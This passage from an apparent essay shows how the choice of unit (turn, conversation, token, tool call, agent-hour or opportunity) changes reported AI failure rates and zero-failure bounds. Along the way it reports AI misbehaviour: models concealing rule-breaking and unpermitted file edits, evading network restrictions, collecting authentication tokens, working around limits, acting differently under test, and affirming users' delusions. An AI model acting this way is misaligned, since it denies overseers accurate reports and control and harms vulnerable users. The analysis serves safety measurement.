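At the realised rate for calculator hacking, p is 0.000352. A ten-turn conversation has a 0.35% chance of containing a failure, and a user with 1,000 turns has about a 30% chance of having encountered one. The table applies the same formula to four of the GPT-5.4 categories.

| Failure | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Realised per 100,000 turns | Chance in a 10-turn conversation | Chance for a user with 1,000 turns |
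|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.35% | 30% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.1% | 67% |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 3.2% | 96% |

The last two columns use the realised rates. "Fabricated facts" means the model presents something as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it isn't.

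If failures are independent, "35 per 100,000 turns" and "three in ten regular users" describe the same behaviour, but the first sounds negligible and the second sounds like a defect that somebody should fix. Counting users is less informative when a failure is common, because each user is counted only once, however often they encounter it. For example, the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 per turn. Counted by users with 1,000 turns each, the same error would mean forecasting that 72% were affected when the actual share was 96%, which looks much less serious.

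However, independence is a strong assumption. At the rate for calculator hacking, a thousand turns contain 0.352 failures on average. Among users with a thousand turns each, 30% would see at least one failure if turns were independent, and 35% would if no user saw more than one. If all the failures fell on one user in a hundred, only 1% would be affected, and each of them would see about 35. Calculator hacking may well be concentrated in fewer users than the formula implies, because it requires a question that involves arithmetic, and some people ask many more of those than others.

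The rate per turn is the same in all three cases, so a sample of turns can't show which one applies, but it can still measure that rate accurately. ChatGPT has so many users that few of the 700,000 sampled turns are likely to come from the same person, so clustering has little effect on the estimate. Clustering is a problem only when one converts the rate into a share of users.

Counting turns can make a deployment record look much stronger than it is when the turns come from relatively few customers. Suppose that 1,000 customers have each used a model for 1,000 turns without a failure. If the turns are independent, the zero-failure bound is 3 per million turns. But if a failure depends on something fixed for each customer, such as the customer's instructions to the model, there have been only 1,000 independent trials. Up to 0.3% of new customers could then have a setup that triggers the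 failure, perhaps on the first day.

The rate per turn can also drift over time. In the study, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within a single model's life than it changed from one model to the next, though Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during that time. A user's thousand turns might span many such weeks, so even the average rate in the formula is approximate.

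### Do rare events cluster in a few users?

Measuring clustering requires figures for users and messages from the same period, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides. Its figures describe signs of distress or attachment in users, not failures by the model.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
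| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |

If signs of psychosis or mania were scattered at random over all messages, the share of users showing them in a week would be about 0.01% multiplied by the average number of messages per user. An average of seven messages a week would give 0.07%, which is the reported share. If the average is higher, the signs are concentrated in fewer people than chance would produce. With an average of 28, for instance, random scattering would affect 0.28% of users, four times the reported share, so the users in the reported share would each account for four such messages a week on average.

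OpenAI does not give the average number of messages per user in this post, so the figures alone don't establish how strong the clustering is. But ChatGPT's active users very probably send more than one message a day on average, and someone in a manic episode would probably show signs of it in more than one message. For emotional reliance, the break-even point is five messages a week. The two figures on suicide can't be compared in this way, because the message figure covers a broader set of signs than the user figure.

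The share of users is the better guide to how many people may need help, which The Decoder put at about 560,000 a week for psychosis and mania. It also depends on the length of the period, while the share of messages may not. In a stable group of users, the share over a year would still be about 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis every week, but would approach 3.6% if different people did so each week. A rate per user is therefore incomplete without its period, which could be a week, a year or the time a person has had an account.

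Rare signs are also hard to count in any unit. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages, it would produce as many false alarms as there are messages in OpenAI's reported count for psychosis and mania.

These numbers can't be combined with the deployment simulation to find out how often the model responds badly when a user shows signs of trouble, because the two studies used different definitions, covered different months and may not have counted messages in the same way. For emotional reliance, OpenAI reports signs in about 30 messages per 100,000, while in the simulation study GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy dependence in 32.1 responses per 100,000. Dividing the second figure by the first would give an impossible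 failure rate of more than 100%. OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in this area by about 80% in real use, but does not give the rate that remained.

### Patterns that only a conversation reveals

Some harms are hard to see in a single message. OpenAI has written that signs of risk can be "spread across messages". A model that agrees with a user's suspicions forty times may be reinforcing a delusion, even if each reply would seem ordinary on its own.

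Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often a conversation has the potential to be disempowering. They define a disempowering conversation as one that leads users towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. One Claude model screened out conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the disempowerment potential of the rest from "none" to "severe".

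| Severe potential for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Distorted value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. In a validation test, the screening step missed slightly more than a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would make these rates a little too low. Mistakes in the ratings could make them either too high or too low.

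A conversation is a natural unit here because the definition of a severe case often refers to a pattern. For example, value judgements count as severely distorted when the user "systematically outsources moral judgment" to the model. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being watched or persecuted over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Someone grading one response from such a conversation might see only a bit of flattery. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss problems that build up over time.

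The average also combines topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

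Conversations are also awkward to count because users decide when one ends. One person may keep a single thread going for months, while another starts a new one every morning. The same 300 exchanges could be counted as one severe conversation or as 30 mild ones.

For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't link conversations from the same user. The rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations is therefore a poor guide to how many people are affected. If every user had 20 conversations, the share of users with at least one severe case of distorted beliefs could be as low as 0.076%, if every conversation of an affected user was severe, or as high as 1.5%, if no user had more than one. A small group of users with repeated severe cases might need personal support, whereas occasional ones spread across many users would be better addressed by changing how the model is trained.

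Harm is also difficult to confirm from a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. But someone who sends a message drafted by Claude and regrets it a week later may never return to the conversation to say so. The researchers treat these rates as probable lower bounds.

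### What is an "interaction"?

Sharma and colleagues use "conversations" and "interactions" interchangeably, which causes no confusion because they give the total of 1.5 million. The word "interactions" is more of a problem when a paper gives no total.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of the model sometimes took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic describes these as a few rare instances during internal testing, making up "<0.001% of interactions".

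Anthropic does not define "interaction" at this point or say how many interactions there were. The word could mean a single turn or an entire work session. If sessions averaged 50 turns, a ceiling of one case per 100,000 turns would allow one case per 2,000 sessions, so a ceiling of one case per 100,000 sessions would be 50 times as strict.

Other figures in the same document use other units:

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Unit |
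|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule and concealing it | below 0.001% | interactions |
| Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring | below 0.0001% | Claude Code transcripts |
| Attempts to get around restrictions | below 0.01% | completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | below 0.0002% | completions |
| Attempts to get around network restrictions during training | about 0.05% | training episodes |

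Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and a completion usually means a single response from the model. The upper limits in the first two rows differ by a factor of ten, although the rows describe similar behaviour. The difference may come from the unit, the kind of use each figure covers, or a stricter standard for a "clear" case.

The rows on cover-ups and dishonesty can't be ranked by frequency without knowing how long the transcripts are, because a coding transcript can contain many completions. The ceiling for dishonesty, 0.0002% of completions, is only twice the ceiling for cover-ups, 0.0001% of transcripts. But if transcripts averaged 100 completions, dishonesty at that rate could affect up to 0.02% of transcripts, which is 200 times the ceiling for cover-ups.

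The reported cases and rates suggest minimums for the missing totals. Anthropic describes three cases of concealment. If the first rate is simply the number of cases divided by the number of interactions, there must have been more than 300,000 interactions. By the same reasoning, at least one clear cover-up at a rate below one in a million implies more than a million transcripts. The true totals could be far larger. Elsewhere, Anthropic mentions "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, but one can't calculate a rate from that count.

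Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training in response to the earlier incidents and found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It warns that the rate could be higher where the opportunity to cover something up is more obvious. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report with it how many transcripts of the final version it monitored. If it monitored 100,000, the zero-failure bound would be 3 per 100,000, thirty times the ceiling reported for the earlier versions.

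## What do tokens, tool calls and agent-hours measure?

A conversation is a reasonable unit when most conversations are short exchanges of text. It works badly for an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, because one request can set off hundreds of actions. Developers can count an agent's work more finely in tokens, tool calls or hours of running time, but any of these counts can rise or fall while the risk stays the same.

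### When one run contains hundreds of actions

Williams and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their simulations from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work, sampled uniformly from runs for which the full state of the code was available. They note that a typical agentic trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change files and services outside the conversation.

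Researchers need only the text to replay a chat, but to replay an agent's run they also need to know what each command would have returned. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage they are trying to forecast, so the team had another model simulate the results. This simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared each run's real ending with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

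If a type of misbehaviour never appeared in 120,000 simulated endings, its zero-failure bound would be 2.5 per 100,000 endings. This is not comparable to a rate per 100,000 chat turns. Each ending is also a single turn, but the last turn of a coding run may contain dozens of actions.

Turns vary widely in length, even within one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. A count of turns would have given a 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn the same weight, and would not have shown that the longest turns were getting longer.

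The number of turns also depends on how closely people supervise. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. If each intervention starts a new turn, the average session went from 6.4 turns to 4.3. With the same number of failures per session, the failure rate per turn would have risen by about half because people intervened less.

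### Tokens: easy to log, hard to interpret

Tokens are usually the easiest unit for developers to count, because they largely determine how much computing a model needs and what customers pay. The count also helps in planning oversight, since an automated monitor has to read the tokens it checks. But a rise in tokens may reflect longer work or longer thinking as well as more use. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, but occasions for misbehaviour may not be growing as fast as that demand.

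Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer. If a developer increases the amount of reasoning and the model uses 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, exposure measured in tokens rises fivefold, even if the model sends the same email. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model's tokeniser splits a document into 1,000 tokens and its successor's splits it into 1,250, the second model's failure rate per token will appear a fifth lower for the same behaviour.

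For agents, the largest distortion comes from repeated context. Before each action, an agent normally processes everything in the run so far, including its instructions, earlier commands and their results. Suppose that each tool call adds s tokens to this history. The model processes s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second, and so on. Over k calls the total is

s × (1 + 2 + … + k) = s × k(k + 1)/2.

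If a run makes 200 calls and each adds 500 tokens, it contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text, but the model processes about 10 million because each call includes the earlier text again. A thousand runs without a failure would support an upper bound of 30 failures per billion distinct tokens, or 0.3 per billion processed tokens. A developer that publishes a rate per token should therefore say whether the total includes repeated text. Developers often store the processed form of earlier text to save computing, which makes it even less clear which tokens a log includes.

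In this example, tokens processed grow roughly with the square of the number of actions, so a run of 400 calls would use about four times as many tokens as a run of 200. If every action carried the same small risk, the longer run would be only twice as likely to go wrong. The slope test on tokens would then return about 0.5 instead of 1, and forecasts based on token counts would be too high for longer runs.

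Most tokens in an agent's run also carry no action. They are reasoning, file contents or error messages, and a token count gives each of them the same weight as the token that makes a command delete a database. Tokens are a better unit when the failure is in the text itself. A model that writes twice as many paragraphs of history has roughly twice as many chances to invent a date, so a rate per token of finished text (excluding reasoning and repeated context) would be sensible.

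### Tool calls: closer to the effects

An agent affects the outside world through its tool calls, so counting them gives a measure closer to the harm a developer worries about. Tool calls are also sometimes the only practical unit. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from customers' software into sessions, so its study of autonomy used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is one product, used overwhelmingly for programming.

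Claude then classified each call from its context:

| Claude's classification | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appeared to be irreversible | 0.8% |
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
| A human appeared to be in the loop in some way | 73% |

Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as one example of an irreversible action. Safeguards include restricted permissions and required human approval.

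If a model made a million tool calls with this mix and nobody found a failure, the bound on its failure rate would be 3 per million calls. Only about 8,000 of those calls would be irreversible actions, so the bound for irreversible actions alone would be about 375 per million, or one in 2,700. A developer worried mainly about irreversible actions has much less evidence than the million calls suggest, because the total counts reading a file the same as deleting one.

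The 0.8% figure can also make irreversible actions sound rarer than they are. At that rate, runs of 200 tool calls would include an average of 1.6 irreversible actions each. In each run, an agent might spend 199 calls reading files and testing code, then make one call that releases the result to customers. Only 0.5% of its calls would be irreversible, but every run would contain one.

Anthropic points out that a random sample of tool calls overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in its sample. Such shares describe the total volume of agent activity, and the typical customer's agent could look quite different.

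How much a tool call tells us about a model also depends on whether a person supervised it. When a person approves each command, a clean record is partly due to that person, so it is weaker evidence about the same model running alone. The study found no apparent human involvement in 27% of calls. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes classified calls as having involvement when they had none. People also tend to let agents run alone more as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

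If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, about 2,200 of every million calls would be both irreversible and unsupervised. They are probably related, since a sensible customer would require approval for the riskiest actions first, which would lower the number. But people were involved in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, so supervision may be least common in some of the most important runs.

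One could weight each call by its risk. Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the action could cause substantial harm. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, while sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. A total of these scores would give the chemical transfer more weight than the reminder. But Anthropic treats the scores as a guide to which actions are riskier than others, so there is no reason to count one chemical transfer as 2.8 meeting reminders.

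Some of the riskiest actions may never have happened outside a test. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were carried out. If a deployment record includes calls made during tests, the developer needs to separate them from the rest, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

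The amount of work in a tool call also varies. An agent can delete 10,000 files in 10,000 separate calls, or write a script that deletes them all in one. If a new model runs ten commands per call and the old one ran one, the new model makes a tenth as many calls for the same work. Its incident rate per call is then ten times higher, even if the risk per command is the same. A model that spread the same commands over more calls would look safer. A developer comparing two models by tool call should check that both divide their work into calls in a similar way, or count the commands inside each call.

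### Agent-hours: how much running time?

Running time is a natural unit for hazards that build up while an agent works. An agent may lose track of an early instruction as its history grows, or meet the same obstacle so often that it tries something drastic. OpenAI saw one such case while monitoring its internal coding agents. After hundreds of prompts asking for the time, a model began to reply with commands of its own, including one to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. A test that stopped after ten prompts would probably have missed it.

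The totals can become very large. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on figures that the company released in September. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. At 30,000, the agents accumulate

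30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours a day,

which would take a single agent 82 years. If a day went by without some type of failure, the upper bound on its rate would be about 4.2 per million agent-hours. A clean month of 31 days would lower it to 0.13 per million.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. If all those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. The monitor would then have blocked one decision per 1,050 agent-hours, or nearly 700 a day across the platform. A blocked decision isn't necessarily a failure, but someone reviewing the blocks would find the daily number much more useful than the fraction.

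The conversion between decisions and hours depends on the model and how it is run. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If the whole process sped up by that factor, an agent making 45 decisions an hour would make about 112, and any risk attached to each decision would be 2.5 times as high per hour. The faster model's failure rate per agent-hour would look worse, although customers would have good reason to welcome the speed. An agent that spends most of an hour waiting for a slow test to finish has the opposite effect, because it adds running time but hardly any behaviour to examine.

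Parallel work creates another ambiguity. Suppose an agent divides a ten-hour job among ten subagents, which finish in an hour. The work took ten agent-hours but one hour by the clock. Agent-hours better measure how much the agents did, while elapsed time is more relevant to a person who has to notice trouble and step in before the job ends. Neither is enough for a hazard that comes from the agents influencing one another. Measuring that hazard depends partly on what counts as one failure.

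An even more serious problem is that a total in agent-hours doesn't show how long individual runs lasted. For example, 100,000 clean runs of one hour and 1,000 clean runs of ten hours add up to 110,000 agent-hours, the same total as 110,000 clean runs of one hour.

| Part of the record | Clean agent-hours | Upper bound per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 110,000 | 27 |
| Hours after the first | 9,000 | 333 |
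| Tenth hour only | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The overall bound of 27 would be a poor guide for a customer who plans to run agents for ten hours at a time. If the risk rises during a run, the record contains little evidence about the later hours, when the risk is highest. More one-hour runs would not help, just as switching on a million light bulbs for an hour would reveal little about how they wear out. Anthropic's 720,000 agent-hours a day could consist mainly of short runs or of runs lasting many hours, and the two would have very different implications for hazards that build up during a run.

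Reliability engineers often describe such changes with the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of surviving to time t without a failure as

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale and k determines whether the hazard (the risk of failing in the next moment, given survival so far) rises or falls. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Compare a single run of 100 hours with 100 runs of one hour each. Both contain 100 agent-hours, and if k = 1 they carry the same total hazard. If k = 2, the long run carries 100 times as much. If k = 0.6, it carries only about a sixth as much. Adding up agent-hours from runs of different lengths is therefore safe only when k is close to 1.

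### Human time and the half-life of an agent

Research on whether agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks mostly measures task length in human working time. METR's "time horizon" is an example. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first works out how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

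METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The five hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, whereas the 42 minutes are clock time. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly. An agent might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, in which case dividing failures by human hours would give one-fifteenth of the rate that dividing by agent-hours would.

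Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's rationale was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones in which failing any link fails the whole, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

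If an agent's hazard rate is constant, the longest task it completes 80% of the time should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. A constant hazard fit human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded in more than 20% of attempts at that length.

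In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure probably falls during a task, rather than staying constant as the half-life model assumes. A re-analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull distribution, in which a value of k below 1 means that the risk falls. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The two models' predictions differ most far from the 50% horizon. With k = 0.6, an agent would succeed on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model. Its 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with about a seventieth under the half-life model. METR's own type of curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull and put the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, so Ord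 called horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

However, the measured hazard can fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task. Suppose that, at every length, half of an agent's tasks carry a constant hazard of 0.1 per human-hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1. The agent succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave the same 64% success rate at one hour would give only 16% at four hours. The hazard appears to decline because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

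*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a standard model in which some tasks are harder than others at every length. It shows that if a Weibull curve across tasks has k = 0.6, k within a task could be any value from 0.6 upwards, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not settle which, because the ambiguity remains even if the curve is known perfectly.

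Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. In this model, two independent runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises with k = 2, it is as likely as succeeding once at a task of about 1 hour 25 minutes. When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, the 95% interval did not indicate a falling hazard for any AI model. The intervals pointed to a rising hazard for the five frontier models in METR's earlier dataset. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

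These results rest on strong assumptions, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. Zhao also acknowledges that the apparent rise may have another explanation, which is that human time is such a loose measure of difficulty that, among tasks of the same length, an agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. There is independent evidence that the measure is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

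For a deployment record, these studies are useful mainly as a warning about averages, because they measure failure to complete a task rather than misbehaviour. An agent may give up on a task without harming anybody, or complete it by breaking a rule. If an agent gets past obstacles by ignoring restrictions, it could even become less likely to fail and more likely to misbehave as it works, and METR's curves would not show this.

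A developer with full logs can see when in a run each incident occurred, so it can compare the failure rate in the first hour with the rate in the fifth. This comparison can mislead if people stop troublesome runs early, because the runs that remain will have a lower failure rate even if no individual run becomes safer over time.

### One clean record in four units

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its own coding agents, covering tens of millions of trajectories from its employees' work. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate testing, and none at the highest severity.

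"Tens of millions" of trajectories could mean one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories if the total was 10 million, or one per 50,000 if it was 50 million. Deliberate tests also make the rate hard to interpret. Suppose 600 of the alerts came from 1,000 test runs and 400 from 10 million ordinary ones. The alert rate would be 60% in tests and one in 25,000 in ordinary work, and the combined rate of one in 10,000 would describe neither. To estimate the rate in normal use, OpenAI would have to exclude the tests from both the alert and trajectory counts.

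There were no alerts at the highest severity, so the zero-failure bound applies, provided that the monitor would have recognised a case that severe. The table uses the low figure of 10 million trajectories and assumes averages of 200 tool calls, 10 minutes and 1 million tokens per trajectory. These averages are illustrative, although 200 tool calls is consistent with the "hundreds" that Williams and colleagues describe.

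| Unit | Clean record | Upper bound on failure rate | Upper bound on failures in an equal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 10 million | 300 per billion | 3 |
| Agent-hour | 1.67 million | 1,800 per billion | 3 |
| Tool call | 2 billion | 1.5 per billion | 3 |
| Token | 10 trillion | 0.0003 per billion | 3 |

The bound per tool call is 200 times smaller than the bound per trajectory, but OpenAI would have obtained it without watching any more actions, and the forecast for another five months of the same work is unchanged.

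The smaller number also treats the calls in a run as independent trials, although they are linked in much the same way as one customer's turns. An agent that sets out to copy confidential files may need ten tool calls to do it. Let q be the chance that a run goes wrong, m the number of calls per run and c the average number of bad calls in a run that goes wrong. The failure rate per call is then

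p = q × c/m.

A clean record of 10 million runs limits q to 300 per billion, however many calls the runs contain. With m = 200, the bound on p is 1.5 per billion only if a bad run contains exactly one bad call (c = 1). If it contains ten, the bound is 15 per billion, and if every call in a bad run is bad, the bound is 300 per billion, the same as the bound on q. Treating the 2 billion calls as independent trials implicitly assumes that c = 1.

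If employees gave the agents longer jobs, the forecasts would diverge, as they did in the move from chat to agents. The number of calls might then be a poor predictor. OpenAI found that its agents could be too quick to work around restrictions to finish a user's task. How often they do this probably depends on how often they run into a restriction, which could happen on the third call of a short run or never in a run of 400 calls.

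## How can opportunities to misbehave be counted?

Only occasions when a model had an opportunity to misbehave provide evidence about its propensity to do so. An opportunity requires both access and some reason to use it. Ten million conversations about recipes and homework offer no chance to sabotage safety research. Access alone would add little evidence if sabotage were pointless, for instance if the model could only corrupt files that nobody would ever open.

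If each conversation offers at most one opportunity, the failure rate per conversation is

p = o × g,

where o is the share of conversations that offer an opportunity and g is the chance that the model misbehaves when it has one. Suppose model A gets an opportunity in one conversation in a million and takes half of them, while model B gets one in every 200 conversations and takes one in 10,000. Both fail once per 2 million conversations, but most people would much rather give model B access to their servers.

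After N conversations without a failure, the upper bound on p, the failure rate per conversation, is 3/N. The upper bound on g, the failure rate per opportunity, is therefore 3/(o × N), where o is the average number of opportunities per conversation. Since o × N is the total number of opportunities, counting them requires an estimate of o. Irreversible tool calls are easier to identify than opportunities, but they are a rough substitute, since a routine email to a customer can't be undone and may still give a misaligned model no opportunity to misbehave.

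### Failure on demand

Engineers have long had this problem with equipment that is idle most of the time. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may have to close only once in several years, when the pressure climbs too high. If it seized up a week after installation, it would keep accumulating failure-free hours until the first emergency.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, rates safety functions in one of two units, depending on how often they have to act. If a function has to act no more than once a year, the standard uses its average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. If the function acts more often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. Both scales have four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

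| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). By the zero-failure bound, 500 clean demands support a failure probability of at most 0.6%, within the range for level 2. Reaching the edge of level 4 would take about 30,000 clean demands. A clean record alone wouldn't be enough for either rating, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the system.

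The unit of exposure for AI can also be matched to the pattern of demands. A chat assistant that rarely has anything to sabotage resembles the valve, so its record should be measured per opportunity. An agent with permanent control of a company's servers is closer to a system in continuous use, so a rate per agent-hour may suit it better.

Recognising a demand is much harder with AI. The plant's engineers decide in advance what pressure should close the valve, and a gauge records every time the pressure reaches that level. With a model, somebody has to read the transcript and judge whether it had a good chance to falsify an experiment, because no instrument records this.

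Engineers can also create demands by testing equipment. If a valve fails silently at a rate of λ per year and they test it every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. For a valve that fails once a century on average and that they test every year, this probability is about 0.5%. The test is informative because the valve behaves much the same whether an engineer or an emergency triggers it, which may not be true of a language model.

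### A procedure for counting

Anthropic's reports list several pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including planting backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in code. A developer could estimate the number of opportunities to do this as follows.

1. **Define the misbehaviour.** "Sabotage" is too broad to label. "Deliberately adding a backdoor to code that other people will run" is narrow enough.
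2. **List the access and circumstances it needs.** The model must be able to change the code, the code must protect something worth reaching, and the change must have a realistic chance of getting past whoever reviews it.
3. **Label a random sample of transcripts.** The labellers, whether people or another model, decide for each transcript whether all the conditions held.
4. **Correct for labelling errors.** This requires an estimate of how many opportunities the labellers miss and how often they see one that isn't there.
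5. **Scale up.** Multiply the corrected share by the number of conversations in the whole record.

Labellers should ideally see each transcript only up to the point where the model could have misbehaved. If they know what it did next, they may overlook opportunities it didn't take.

Opportunities are harder to count with agents, which can create their own. During internal trials, Anthropic observed Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which grant access to other systems. An agent that collects these tokens will have more opportunities to misbehave than one that doesn't, even if both receive the same tasks. The share o therefore depends partly on the model, and the developer can't assume it will be the same for a successor.

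The developer also needs a rule for opportunities that last through many actions. If an unguarded password is in view for 200 tool calls, counting 200 opportunities would repeat the mistake of treating linked actions as independent trials. Counting one per run is safer, unless the circumstances change enough to present a new choice.

Anthropic has done something similar on a very small scale. To test the coding monitor, its staff selected five real transcripts because they presented good opportunities for malicious actions, and then edited them. The February report doesn't give the frequency of such transcripts, which this procedure would measure.

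### Why false alarms matter more than misses

When opportunities are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 100,000 transcripts contain five opportunities, and the labeller finds 80% of opportunities but also flags one in 10,000 ordinary transcripts. It will flag about four real opportunities and ten false ones. Counting all 14 as real and scaling up to 10 million conversations would give 1,400 opportunities instead of 500, and the upper bound on g would be 0.21% instead of 0.6%.

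Epidemiologists correct for imperfect screening tests with a formula that works here too:

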